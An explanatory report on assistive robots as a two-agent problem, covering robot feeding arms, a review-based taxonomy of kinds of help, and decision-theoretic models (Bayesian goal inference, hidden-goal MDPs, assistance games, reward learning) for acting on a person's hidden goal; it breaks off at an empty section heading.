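# Assistance as a two-agent problem: how a helper should act on another person's goals

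## What separates a helper from a robot with a task of its own

Assistive robots help particular people do what they are trying to do. Examples include wheelchairs that steer through crowded rooms, robots that coach stroke patients through their exercises, and arms that feed people who cannot lift a fork. Here, "the helper" means the machine and "the person" means the human it serves. The helper chooses its own movements, but the person decides the goal, which the helper often has to infer. Assistance is therefore a problem with two agents, the person and the helper.

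In an experiment reported in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), volunteers used a robot arm with a fork to eat from a plate holding three bites of food. In one condition, the arm chose the bite by itself. One participant found this the fastest and easiest way to eat, but complained that "it did not account for the marshmallow I wanted."

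A robot arm can make this mistake while working as designed. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Robot-Assisted Feeding*, recorded 2,450 attempts by a robot to skewer 16 kinds of food, and trained a neural network to predict from a camera image how likely each of six skewering movements was to succeed. Given a full plate, their system compares all six movements for every visible item and chooses the item and movement with the highest predicted success. On the three-bite plate, that makes eighteen options. If the best movement for the carrot has a 90% chance of success and the best for the marshmallow has a 70% chance, the arm brings the carrot. The training data would count this as a success as long as the carrot stayed on the fork for five seconds after lifting.

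Feng and colleagues wrote that a feeding system should also consider what people like and the order in which they eat, but they left both aside to work on picking food up. Later projects included them. *SPARCS* (2022), a framework for caregiving robots, includes a study in which 14 participants stated whether they save their favourite food for last, eat it first or mix, and then recorded the order of their bites over six meals. A model trained on these answers and records predicted the order of bites in the seventh meal, and satisfaction improved. The sample is small, but people clearly differ in how they eat. The planner in *FLAIR* (2024), a system for whole dishes such as spaghetti with meatballs, looks for a sequence of bites that suits the eater and that the robot can pick up efficiently.

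### Free in its actions, bound in its goal

The rest of this report uses the definition in *Helping People Through Space and Time* (Newman, Aronson and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 200 papers on assistive robots. The review describes these robots as "autonomous in action but subordinate in goal to a human partner."

Their notation starts with the general case of a human and a robot interacting. The robot has a state $s_r$ (the angles of its joints, what is on the fork), the person or "user" has a state $s_u$ (her posture, her hand on the joystick), and the environment has a state $s_e$ (where the bites are). Together these form the mutual state $s_m = (s_r, s_u, s_e)$. The robot takes actions $a_r$ from a set $A_r$, and the person takes actions $a_u$ from a set $A_u$. Both kinds of action can change the mutual state, so each agent can affect what the other does next. Each also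 has a goal, $g_r$ for the robot and $g_u$ for the person, and in the general case the two goals need not be related. For example, $g_r$ could be "some bite is on the fork" while $g_u$ is "the marshmallow is on the fork".

Assistance adds the restriction that the person alone sets the goal for both agents, so $g_r = g_u = g$. They act until they reach a mutual state in which $g$ is true. The restriction does not change the helper's action set $A_r$, so the helper can still approach the marshmallow from the left or the right, tilt the fork early or late, or wait for the person to move first.

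| Case | Who chooses the machine's actions | Who sets the goal | At the plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, such as a white cane | The person | The person | An ordinary fork goes where the hand takes it |
| Conventional autonomous robot | The robot | The robot, by a measure its designers built in | The arm brings the bite it can skewer most reliably |
| Assistant | The helper | The person | The arm finds its own way to the marshmallow |
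| Equal collaborator | The robot, while the person chooses hers | Both, by reaching agreement | Arm and person negotiate over the next bite |

Newman and colleagues describe the conventional robot as having full control over its goals. This slightly overstates the robot's control, since an engineer chose the goal, but the important point for the comparison is that the person at the plate cannot change it.

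An obvious objection to the whole scheme is that people build every robot to help somebody. Newman and colleagues acknowledge this. They note that Wandke had the same problem with computer software in 2005, because if assistance means any benefit to the user, nearly every technical artefact provides it. Wandke narrowed the term to systems that bridge a gap between users and a technology they find unfamiliar or too burdensome to operate. Newman and colleagues instead stop sorting machines into assistive and non-assistive ones. They treat assistance as a perspective that an analyst can take on almost any robot, and consider it useful if it reveals design problems that feeding arms, wheelchairs and coaching robots have in common.

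If we accept this reply, a buyer can no longer learn much from the label "assistive". Still, an analyst who takes the perspective must name a target of assistance, meaning someone whose goals the machine is meant to advance, and whether the machine counts as a helper can depend on who that is. Feng and colleagues point out that feeding is one of a caregiver's most time-consuming jobs. Their arm is a good helper for a caregiver who wants the plate emptied with few dropped bites, but not for the person who wants the marshmallow. Once the target is named, a fairly sharp test is to keep the plate the same and see whether the machine's behaviour changes when the person changes her mind. An assistant's behaviour should change, but an arm that ranks bites by ease of skewering will go for the same one as before.

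### Subordinates, partners and teachers

Newman and colleagues took the idea of subordination from *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors* (Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet, 2012), which studies pairs of agents in physical contact, such as two people sawing a log or carrying a table. In this framework, each agent tries to keep a cost low. The cost is made up of error (how far the task is from done) and effort (the energy spent on it). The type of relationship between the two agents depends on whose error and whose effort each agent's cost includes.

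In a collaboration, each agent counts both its own error and effort and its partner's. The arrangement is symmetric, with no roles assigned beforehand. In assistance, which Jarrassé and colleagues call the "master-slave" scheme, both the person and the helper count only the person's error and effort, so the helper ignores its own effort. In education, which looks similar from the outside, the teacher counts the student's error and the teacher's own effort. To save effort, the teacher leaves the student to do as much of the work as possible. By this standard, many of the factory machines sold as "collaborative robots" are misnamed, because they follow and support the operator's movements, which is assistance.

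Jarrassé and colleagues simulated two agents attached to a single mass that they had to move two metres along a line. Under assistance, the helper supplied 2.7 times as much effort as the person, measured as squared force added up over time. Under collaboration, the two shared the effort about equally and finished sooner. Under education, the teacher supplied 0.75 times the student's effort when the student was keen, and 3.59 times when the student was lazy. These figures follow from numerical weights that the researchers chose, so they illustrate the framework but don't test it against real pairs. Still, they show that a teacher can supply most of the effort, as a helper does, so an observer cannot identify the relationship from the division of effort alone.

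The difference between assistance and education matters in practice for people recovering from an injury. Sawers and Ting (2014), in *Perspectives on human-human sensorimotor interactions for the design of rehabilitation robots*, describe assistance as an end-solution, something the person will go on using, whereas education aims to make the teacher unnecessary. An arm that spears the marshmallow for the person at the plate helps her if she wants lunch, but hinders her if she has had a stroke and wants to relearn how to use a fork. According to Jarrassé and colleagues, stroke survivors regain movement only when they actively try to move. A teaching robot can still be an assistant under Newman and colleagues' definition, as long as learning is the goal the person has set.

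Sawers and Ting accept the framework as a starting point but find cases that fit it badly. Some research on motor learning suggests that people learn more when their errors are made larger, so a therapist might push against a patient's movement. No cost function that minimises the patient's error would produce that behaviour. In partner dancing, the roles are unequal from the start, but the leader is neither assisting nor teaching.

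### When the helper does not know the goal

So far the helper has known that $g$ is the marshmallow, but usually it has to find out the goal. With three bites on a plate, the person could name one, but Javdani and colleagues point out that many goals lie on a continuum, such as how large a bite to cut or where to put down a cup, and nobody can state those precisely. Household goals also shift. A thesis proposal at Carnegie Mellon University gives the example of setting a table, where what people want depends on who is coming to dinner, on what they are currently able to do, and sometimes on a whim. Describing such a goal in full might require demonstrating the entire task, which would leave little to help with. The finished thesis, *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors* (Newman, 2024), therefore treats assistance as a case of value alignment, the problem of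 getting a machine to pursue what people value, and has the robot learn from what people do during the task.

The theory of acting on a hidden goal borrows its vocabulary from the mathematics of decisions:

- A **reward** is a number for how good a step or an outcome is. Many roboticists work with cost instead, which is reward with the sign reversed.
- A **policy** is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.
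- A **Markov decision process** (MDP) is a model of choosing actions in sequence. It consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, where those probabilities depend only on the present state and the action taken. Solving it means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.
- A **partially observable Markov decision process** (POMDP) is the same model with part of the state out of sight.
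- A **belief** is the set of probabilities that the decision-maker assigns to whatever it cannot see. In a POMDP the policy goes from beliefs to actions.

Javdani and colleagues describe the feeding arm in these terms by making the person's goal part of the state. If the helper knows the goal, its problem is an MDP in which the next state depends on the person's action as well as its own. If it doesn't know the goal, its problem is a fairly mild POMDP, because it can observe the arm and the food and only $g$ is hidden.

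The helper updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Write $b(g)$ for the probability it gives to goal $g$ before the person acts in state $s$. After she takes action $a_u$, the new probability is

$$b'(g) = \frac{p(a_u \mid s, g)\, b(g)}{\sum_{g'} p(a_u \mid s, g')\, b(g')}$$

The term $p(a_u \mid s, g)$ is the human model, the helper's assumption about how a person with goal $g$ would act. Say the marshmallow lies on the left, the banana in the middle and the carrot on the right, and the helper starts with a probability of one third for each. The person pushes the joystick to the left. Suppose the human model gives that push a probability of 0.8 if she wants the marshmallow, 0.3 if she wants the banana and 0.1 if she wants the carrot. The rule then gives a probability of about 67% for the marshmallow, 25% for the banana and 8% for the carrot. A second push to the left raises the marshmallow's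 probability to about 86%.

The helper's calculation is only as accurate as its model of the person. If she pushed left to steer around a glass of water on her way to the carrot, the helper has become more confident in the wrong goal. The model also treats her only as a source of evidence, which leaves out the possibility that she might choose her movements in order to be understood. Assistance games include this possibility by treating the person and the helper as two players with one shared reward, which only the person knows at the start.

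### Measuring help against the unaided baseline

Helping takes more than bringing the right bite. Newman and colleagues have the helper start by assuming that the person would do the task alone, and then choose the actions that improve most on this unaided baseline. In the vocabulary above, the amount of help is the total reward she can expect with the helper minus the total she can expect without it, where *her* goal determines the reward in both cases.

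Subtracting what the person could have done alone matters because people are rarely idle while they wait for a robot. Suppose a person wants a marshmallow and can steer the robot's arm to it by joystick in one minute. A helper that gets the arm there in twenty seconds saves her forty seconds. A helper that delivers a carrot in ten seconds would score higher on bites delivered per minute, but it leaves her worse off than no help at all, since she has to get rid of the carrot and start again.

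A claim that a robot helps means little without a stated alternative. In their feeding experiment, Javdani and colleagues included a condition in which people steered the arm directly, with no assistance from the software. That is the right comparison for measuring what the software adds, but it doesn't show how people would manage without a robot. Roughly a million adults in the United States need help to eat, by the figure Feng and colleagues cite, and for many of them the alternative to the arm is being fed by another person. Steering the arm directly isn't always practical either. In interviews cited by Javdani and colleagues, users of assistive arms said they generally don't try to eat with them because it takes too much effort. If the alternative is not eating, even the carrot may count as help.

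The baseline also gives the helper more options. Because the person can act too, anything that makes her actions go better will raise the total, whether the helper moves the food, moves her arm or gives her information. One of Newman and colleagues' examples is a headset that shows its wearer the best route for tidying a room without touching any objects itself.

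## The kinds of help robots give, from a review of existing systems

Newman and colleagues sorted existing assistive robots by whether the robot acts on the environment or on the person's body or mind ("space"). They also sorted them by when the robot acts relative to the person's commands ("time") and by how it treats anyone else present ("people").

The review covers robots found by searching the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, with keywords from 74 papers picked by hand from the 2016 to 2020 meetings of the annual Human Robot Interaction conference. The final search, on 29 January 2021, returned about 1,500 papers. Removing venues with fewer than two relevant papers, and most papers more than five years old, left about 465. Two rounds of checking reduced these to just over 200, each describing an interaction that helps somebody and a machine that can take actions.

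A review like this can show the range of designs that researchers have tried, but not which works best, because Newman and colleagues did not grade the studies or combine their results. The number of papers about a design is also a poor guide to how many people use it, since researchers publish on many prototypes that never leave the laboratory. One author read and sorted the papers, and a second reader might have sorted some of them differently.

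### Acting on the environment, the body or the mind

Newman and colleagues give the example of a robot sitting across the table from a person, with a plate of food between them. The robot could shine a light on a morsel that would be easy to pick up, which changes what she knows. It could guide her hand into a good position, which changes her body's state. Or it could pick up the morsel and feed her, which changes the environment. Her goal is the same each time, but the light helps only if she can use a fork, whereas being fed requires little more than chewing and swallowing.

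Most robots that people would call helpful act on the **environment**. The review includes butler robots that carry dirty laundry to the hamper, assembly robots that deliver the next part, and a set of tool drawers that opens the one holding the next tool. A surgical robot holds the patient's skin taut so the surgeon can concentrate on cutting. This kind of help requires little of the person, and it may be the only kind available to someone who can't do the task at all.

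Some tasks require a change to the person's **body**. To help someone bathe, for example, a robot has to bring the person to the bathtub, because moving the bathtub isn't practical. People moved by a machine have little say in what happens, and designers mostly reserve this kind of help for those who can do very little of the task themselves. Walkers and exoskeletons instead add to the person's own movement. In one unusual case, a robot helped visually impaired people with a tangram, a puzzle made of flat shapes. The robot worked out which pieces could go next and guided the player's hand to one of them, and the player did the rest.

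A robot can give too much physical help. *PulseRide* (2025) presents a robotic wheelchair that adjusts its assistance to the rider's exertion, because the rider may need exercise as well as transport. The paper treats how much to assist, and when, as an open question.

Robots in the review help the **mind** by describing a room to someone who can't see it, pointing towards the exit in an emergency, and doing tedious exercises alongside a patient to keep the patient motivated. A robot arm can also help by moving predictably, so that a person working next to it can tell early what it is reaching for.

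A recent example is *Pro²Assist* (2026), a pair of augmented-reality glasses that follows the wearer through a task and offers step-by-step advice. In a study with 20 users, 75% said the advice closely matched what they were doing, but 20% found it somewhat long or excessive. Most of this second group had done the task before. They agreed with the content and timing but wanted fewer words.

The category of mental help has unclear boundaries. Newman and colleagues also include robots that slow down near people and joystick-controlled arms that stay in positions from which they are easy to steer, because both spare the person some planning. By that reasoning, an arm that fetches the marshmallow also gives mental help. The categories are more useful for describing a robot's main effect than for sorting robots into separate groups.

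Sorting by type of device has the same problem. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) uses five groups: socially assistive robots, assistive robots for physical tasks, teleoperated robots, service robots, and ambient sensors that monitor for risks. It notes that the groups often overlap. The list is probably more useful for a care home deciding what to buy. But it puts a robotic arm and an exoskeleton in the same group, although the arm moves the food and the exoskeleton moves the person, and it doesn't prompt a designer to consider whether a light on the plate would be enough.

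### Supportive actions

Some of the most useful help doesn't complete any part of the task. The robot in *How to be Helpful?* (Mangin, Roncone and Scassellati, 2017) helps a person assemble a small table with four legs and 16 screws. It can't turn screws or see how far the work has progressed, but it can bring parts and tools, hold a part steady, clear away what the builder no longer needs, or wait.

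These supportive actions differ in how much of the work they take over. Someone building the table alone would have to fetch the legs, so a robot that brings them does part of her job. She could screw in a leg without anyone steadying it, so holding it is useful only if it makes her work go better. That depends on the builder, and some would rather not have a robot's gripper in the way.

The robot therefore treats her preference about holding as a hidden part of the state, in a POMDP like those described earlier. In the planner's scoring, honouring the preference earns 10 points, each hold subtracts 2, and waiting doesn't change the score. The robot learns what she wants mainly by offering to hold parts and seeing whether she objects. In one recorded session, it estimated a 0.35 probability that the builder wanted parts held. It offered to hold one, the builder pressed an error button, and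 the probability fell to 0.03. For the rest of the session, the robot waited while the builder worked. In another session, the probability reached 0.86 after two holds without a complaint, and the robot kept holding parts.

Four people each built the table twice, averaging 649 seconds when the robot held parts and 747 seconds when it didn't. That is too few people to say much about speed. The experimenters also told them which preference to act out, so the sessions show that the robot can adapt to an objection, but not how many builders would object.

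*Supportive Actions for Manipulation in Human-Robot Coworker Teams* (Bansal, Newbury and colleagues, 2020) uses the same term for a different situation. A person and a robot sat on opposite sides of a table, each collecting blocks of their own colour. The robot sometimes moved one of the person's blocks towards her so that she wouldn't need to reach into the robot's space later. The robot has its own goal and benefits from the clearer table, so this isn't assistance in the sense used here.

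The participants in the experiment seem to have counted not being obstructed as help, even though it saved them little or no time. In the layout where the robot and the person got in each other's way most, the robot made fewer safety stops when it took supportive actions, and the 16 participants rated it a better coworker. In the easier layout they had no preference. The robot took 209 seconds to finish its own blocks when it was supportive, compared with 163 when it wasn't, and the participants did not finish reliably sooner.

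### Waiting for a command, acting before it, or acting alongside

**Reactive** help follows an explicit command. One robot in the review puts a shoe on a person's foot only after the person moves the foot in an agreed way. The person keeps control, and the software can be fairly simple because she decides when the robot begins. But giving commands takes effort and attention, and it takes far more when the command device is much simpler than the robot. To steer an arm with seven joints using a joystick that moves in two directions, for example, the person has to keep switching between modes that each control a different part of the movement.

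**Proactive** help comes before any command. Researchers tested one answer to the joystick problem in a simulated maze, where a robot had to change modes to switch between horizontal and vertical movement. The helper worked out the best direction from the robot's current position and changed the mode by itself, which saved the user time and thought. But if the helper's model of the task is wrong, the user has to notice the unwanted switch and reverse it.

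**Simultaneous** help happens while the person is acting, as when a person and a robot carry a table together. One robot in the review reads electrical signals from a person's muscles so that the two can lift a heavy object jointly. The robot arms that Javdani and colleagues studied also give simultaneous help, combining the person's joystick commands with autonomous movements. According to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a survey of such systems, the person usually supplies the intent and keeps the final say, while the machine steadies the movement and avoids obstacles. A person busy with a task rarely gives clean commands, so the helper has to interpret them, but it finds out almost at once if it has misread the person.

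Timing and space are separate choices, so the eating task allows nine combinations:

| | Reactive | Proactive | Simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | The arm brings the marshmallow when she presses a button | The arm reaches for the water because she usually drinks after a few bites | The arm corrects her joystick movements as she steers towards the marshmallow |
| Body | A support lifts her forearm when she asks | The support lifts her forearm when she looks ready for a bite | The support steadies her hand while she moves the fork |
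| Mind | A voice names the foods on the plate when she asks | A light marks a bite that would be easy to pick up | A tone tells her that the fork is drifting off target |

A robot can also start an action before the person asks for it and finish it afterwards. Huang and Mutlu (2016), in *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a robot arm that serves fruit for smoothies. The customer wears eye-tracking glasses and chooses from a menu of 12 fruits. The software predicts her next request from where she looks, how often and for how long, and gives the prediction a confidence score. If the score is above 0.36, the software plans a movement towards the predicted fruit. If it is above 0.43, the arm carries out part of that movement, going further the higher the score. The arm doesn't grasp anything until she says what she wants.

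Huang and Mutlu delayed the grasp to make mistakes easier to correct. If the arm had already picked up the wrong fruit, it would have to put it down instead of just changing direction. The predictions were right only 56% of the time, but the arm still reached the requested fruit an average of 2.5 seconds sooner than one that waited for the request, partly because many of the wrongly predicted fruits were next to the requested one.

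A robot that moves early may also influence what the person chooses. In *Examining the Effects of Anticipatory Robot Assistance on Human Decision Making*, 99 people chose objects for a robot arm to fetch. The arm moved towards the object it predicted they would choose, moved away from it, or stayed still until they chose. The researchers found trends and comments suggesting that the movement affected people's choices. The evidence is weak, but the possibility matters for defining assistance, because if the arm moves towards a carrot and the person then chooses the carrot, it is no longer clear that she alone set the goal.

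### Whose goals count at the table

Now suppose the person is eating out with friends instead of alone. The arm has to avoid hitting her friends, as it would anyone else, but it doesn't have to get them what they want. Newman and colleagues call people in this position **interactants**, as distinct from targets of assistance.

The task doesn't determine who belongs in which group. A designer could make everyone at the table a target, so that the robot feeds its user and also serves the others, but the robot would then need a way to choose when two people want it at once. The designer could also include only the friend in the next seat. A person who commands the robot isn't necessarily a target. In one system in the review, a remote expert operates a robot that helps an on-site repairer by pointing out parts of a machine.

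The choice changes what counts as success. If the friends are interactants, a test might check that the arm never bumps into them. If they are targets, the test has to check that each of them got what they wanted, and the arm may not be able to satisfy them all when their wishes conflict.

A robot that teaches half a class to lighten the teacher's load has the teacher as its target. The pupils are interactants, so the robot should teach them competently, but it need not directly consider whether they like learning from a robot. Another robot in the review acts as a fellow pupil. Its target is the child, who goes to it by choice and works at their own pace. If both teacher and child are targets, the robot may have to choose between the curriculum and what interests the child. Newman and colleagues offer no general technical solution to such conflicts, which theorists treat as a problem in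 its own right. They ask designers to list the targets and think openly about where the targets' goals differ.

That advice is most useful where one party has more power. Some stroke patients can't produce the facial expressions that people expect in conversation, which may prejudice a doctor against them. A robot could interview them without that bias. But if only the doctor is a target of assistance, nobody has to ask whether the patients would rather talk to the doctor anyway.

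The two groups are not sharply separated, because a target's goals often include other people. *Human-Robot Commensality* (2022) studied when a robot should offer a bite to one of three people eating together, and used social signals from all three to decide. The two companions' signals help the robot time the bite, but the companions are not targets. Still, the user presumably came to enjoy their company, so an arm that interrupts the conversation works against her goals as well as theirs. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) likewise argues that a robot feeding someone in company must attend to the flow of conversation and the behaviour of the group.

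### Newer systems that strain the scheme

The review's search ended in January 2021, and some later robots are hard to place in its categories. *WAFFLE* (2025) is a feeding system whose user wears glasses with a motion sensor and a contact microphone, which pick up head movements, chewing and speech. The robot pauses while she chews or talks, and moves forward when she seems ready for another bite. The help looks proactive because she gives no command, but it also looks simultaneous because her behaviour steers the robot throughout.

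Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) call this implicit control in *Control Without Control*. They analysed comments from people who had used WAFFLE or another feeding robot, CRAFTT, which adjusts its speed and how close it brings the food based on the user's facial expressions, head movements and gaze. Many users felt in control even though they had given no commands. One WAFFLE user with a motor impairment said, "I'm in control of the meal". A few disagreed and preferred a version that waited for them to open their mouths, because that gave them a clear signal to send.

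Newman and colleagues link control mainly to explicit commands, but these comments suggest that a robot can preserve the feeling of control in other ways. The evidence is limited because some of the researchers had helped build the systems, one person coded the comments for each system, and only 2 of the 43 participants across the two studies had motor impairments. The three axes also leave out how an action is performed. One user liked CRAFTT for being faster and another liked it for being slower, although it was acting on the same part of the world at the same point in the meal.

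*Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents ProAgent, a system that people give a standing role and a set of permissions, but no task. It watches continuously, and at each moment it stays silent, speaks to somebody or operates a device. In 60 trials with a small robot, 20 for each of three kinds of situation, its average timing error was between 1.3 and 2.0 seconds. Four general-purpose AI models given the same job were off by between 1.6 and 21 seconds. The errors are measured against reference times, so they don't show whether anybody welcomed the interruption.

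A system like ProAgent has no fixed place on the review's axes, because it can choose case by case whether to inform a person or move an object, and whom to address. In one recorded episode, a person about to leave goes back and picks up a phone, which a butler robot would have fetched itself. The review's categories can still describe each of ProAgent's actions, but not the robot as a whole. The condition that the person sets the goal is also harder to apply, because the system infers a need that nobody has expressed. Yang and colleagues caution that inferring a need does not give the system permission to act on it.

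Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, propose classifying help by what the robot knows instead of by timing. At the lowest level, which they call reactive, the robot knows both the person's goal and how she will go about it. At the middle level, it knows the goal but not how she will go about it. At the highest, it knows neither and has to rely on what it has observed so far. The table-building robot belongs on the middle level, since it knows that the goal is a table but not whether the builder wants parts held. In the review's terms, the same robot is proactive when it brings a leg unasked and simultaneous when it holds the leg while the builder screws it in.

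The newer scheme better shows how much a robot has to guess, and so how badly it could go wrong. In Patel and Chernova's simulated homes, some earlier methods for unprompted help created more work than they saved. Guessing is hard partly because the right action can depend on who is being helped. *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory* (2026) observes that people with different habits need different help in nearly identical scenes, and gives the robot a memory of its user's routine. But what a robot knows doesn't determine how much effort it takes to command or how much control the person keeps, so the older question about timing is still worth asking.

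### What a designer needs to know about the person

The review describes trade-offs between designs without ranking them. These trade-offs suggest that before choosing a design, a designer should first find out what the person can do, because her abilities limit which kinds of help can work and affect how much help is too much. If she can feed herself when a robot steadies her hand, a robot arm that feeds her takes over something she could have done, which she may or may not want.

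How burdensome it is to command a robot depends on the setting as well as the device. Opening one's mouth to signal for each bite is easy when eating alone, but it can interrupt a conversation. In the WAFFLE study, all 15 participants without impairments found the timing appropriate with this method when eating alone, but only 11 did when eating in company. With the wearable sensors, 13 found the timing appropriate in company.

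People also differ in how much control they want, even over the same task. Newman and colleagues point out that a robot may stop being assistive for a person if it uses the kind of timing she likes least. One response is to let users adjust the robot's behavior. FEAST, a feeding system described in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, lets them state their preferences in speech or text and create their own gestures for controlling the robot.

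The harm a surprise could do limits how much a helper should do unasked. A badly timed reminder is a nuisance, but a robot arm holding a fork near someone's face could injure them if it moves unexpectedly. Some robots reduce surprise by showing their plans, for example by lighting up the part of a car door where they are about to work or displaying their intended path in a headset. Others can, like the smoothie arm, do the easily reversed part early, then wait for the person's go-ahead before doing the rest.

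## Theory: choosing an action when the person's goal is hidden

The smoothie arm starts moving once its confidence in a prediction passes 0.43. Decision theory offers a way to choose such a threshold. It depends on how much a right guess helps the person, how much a wrong guess harms her, and what the helper could still find out before acting.

### The person as part of the environment

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, describe assistance as a hidden-goal Markov decision process, a model that Fern and Tadepalli (2010) introduced. It has nine parts:

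$$\langle S, G, A, A', T, R, \pi, I_S, I_G \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states the world can be in, and $G$ is a finite list of goals, such as the dishes a person might want to cook. The person's actions are $A$ and the helper's are $A'$, which usually include doing nothing. $T$ gives the probability of each next state, and $R$ gives the reward for each action. The person acts according to a rule $\pi$, which gives the probability of each of her actions for every state and goal. $I_S$ and $I_G$ are the probabilities of the possible starting states and goals.

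At the start of an episode, the person has a goal that the helper can't see. They take turns, one action each, until they reach the goal or run out of time. The helper sees the state of the world and everything the person does. It tries to maximize the expected total reward, counted from the person's point of view (for instance, −1 for each door she has to open herself).

The hidden-goal problem can be treated as a set of MDPs, one for each goal, where the helper is in one of them but doesn't know which, so its policy can't depend on the current state alone. If the person opens a cupboard, looks in and closes it again, the kitchen is unchanged, but the helper now has evidence about what she is cooking. The belief described earlier keeps track of this evidence.

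The rule $\pi$ is the human model. It allows for a person who acts poorly, but it assumes she has no memory. Her actions depend only on the present state and her goal, so she doesn't, for example, lose patience after the third wrong cup. Fern and colleagues treat this lack of memory as a simplification that a richer model could drop, along with the assumptions of strict turns and a fully visible world.

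A new helper has no record of how its user behaves, so Fern and colleagues have it first assume that she is nearly rational. The probability of an action $a$ is proportional to $e^{K Q(a,s,g)}$, where $Q(a,s,g)$ is how well she would do by taking that action and then finishing the task alone as well as possible. $K$ sets how reliably she picks the better option. If opening one cupboard is better than opening another by one unit of reward, she is about 2.7 times as likely to open it when $K = 1$, and about 20 times as likely when $K = 3$. The helper then adjusts these probabilities as it watches her, so it can learn habits such as always taking the same route.

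### The person as a second player

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the person choices of her own. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. A robot that used this method on a person in the morning might learn that coffee is rewarding, but its goal should be for her to get coffee, not to get coffee for itself.

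They therefore define the two-player game that later researchers call an assistance game:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

The human chooses actions from the set $A^H$, and the robot chooses from $A^R$. $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters. A parameter $\theta$ can represent a single goal, like the marshmallow, or how much the human prefers one food to another. At each step, both players act and receive the same reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. $P_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting state and of $\theta$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

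Both players know $P_0$ and see the state and each other's actions, but only the person sees $\theta$. Because they share the reward, the robot benefits from learning what she wants and she benefits from teaching it, even though the reward has no term for teaching or learning.

| | Hidden-goal model | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| What the helper can't see | One goal from a finite list | The reward parameter $\theta$ |
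| How the person acts | By a fixed rule $\pi$ | By a policy that is part of the solution |
| When they act | In turn | Together, at each step |
| What a solution consists of | A policy for the helper | A pair of policies, one for each player |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard the hidden-goal model as a special case of their game. The main difference is that Fern and colleagues treat the person as part of the environment, so she has no reason to change her behaviour for the helper's benefit.

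Games between players with different information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to reason about everything the other might have seen. Here the only private information is $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a POMDP for an imaginary coordinator who instructs both players. The number of hidden states in this POMDP is at most the number of states in the game times the number of possible values of $\theta$, and an optimal robot can choose its action using only the current state and its belief about $\theta$.

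The coordinator still has many instructions to choose from, because each one must tell the person what to do for *every* value of $\theta$ she might have. With four human actions, six robot actions and three goals, there are $4^3 \times 6 = 384$ joint instructions at each step. With 20 goals, there are more than six trillion. The solution also assumes that the two players can agree on their policies before the person learns $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this infeasible in practice, though they think it could help train people to be better teachers.

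### Fixing the human model

Most working systems avoid the coordinator by assuming that they already know how the person will act. Suppose she follows a fixed policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$. From the helper's side, the probability of the next state is then

$$P(s' \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$$

The sum already accounts for her choice, so the helper is the only decision-maker left. The world changes in ways that depend on a hidden quantity, $\theta$, and her actions are evidence about $\theta$. This makes the problem a POMDP with one decision-maker. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) calls it an "assistance POMDP" and credits the result to 2020 work by Rohin Shah and colleagues.

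The helper's solution is a best response to a particular human policy $\pi_H$, meaning the helper can do no better if the person follows that policy. If the real person behaves differently, the solution is no longer guaranteed to be the best. A person may also choose her actions partly to inform the helper. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what any one action reveals then depends on her whole policy.

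### Learning the goal first, or while helping

A simpler design, called reward learning, uses one module to learn what the person wants and a second to act on the answer. Shah and colleagues compared reward learning with assistance in a 2020 paper, and Shah explained the comparison on the podcast TalkRL.

In one example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so a sensible robot makes the crust, waits for Alice, asks about the filling and finishes the pie. A reward-learning robot can't form this plan because it has to ask all its questions in its first module, before its second module starts baking.

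The second module can still allow for uncertainty by taking probabilities over several rewards and choosing the action with the best expected result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this is optimal once no more evidence can arrive. But the module can't leave part of the job open until an answer arrives.

A robot with a single policy for learning and acting can also judge which questions are worth asking. Shah imagined a household robot that asks its owner when she likes to eat, then what colour she would paint the house, then where she would hide if aliens landed. Every answer would give it information about her preferences, but only a robot that considers what it is likely to be doing can work out that it doesn't need to ask the last question yet.

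The third behaviour is learning in the middle of a task. A robot loading the dishwasher sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie and brings her a mixing bowl and an egg beater. A reward learner could watch her bake today's pie, but could help only the next time she bakes.

Shah said that alternating between learning and acting, say ten steps of each at a time, doesn't solve the problem as long as the modules remain separate. In the pie example, the acting module treats its current belief as final, so it has no reason to stop after making the crust. It may add the apples before the learning module runs again.

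Shah and colleagues show that reward learning is equivalent to a restricted kind of assistance in which all the communication comes first. The best assistance policy therefore cannot do worse than the best reward-learning policy, because it can always ask everything at the start. But this comparison assumes that both policies are optimal and that the model of the human is correct. Shah acknowledged in the interview that optimal assistance is computationally intractable, and a cruder method that a robot can run may do better in a real kitchen.

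The comparison is also about what a machine does once it is running, not how to train it. Engineers could use human feedback to train a system to behave either way.

### The cup and the bowl

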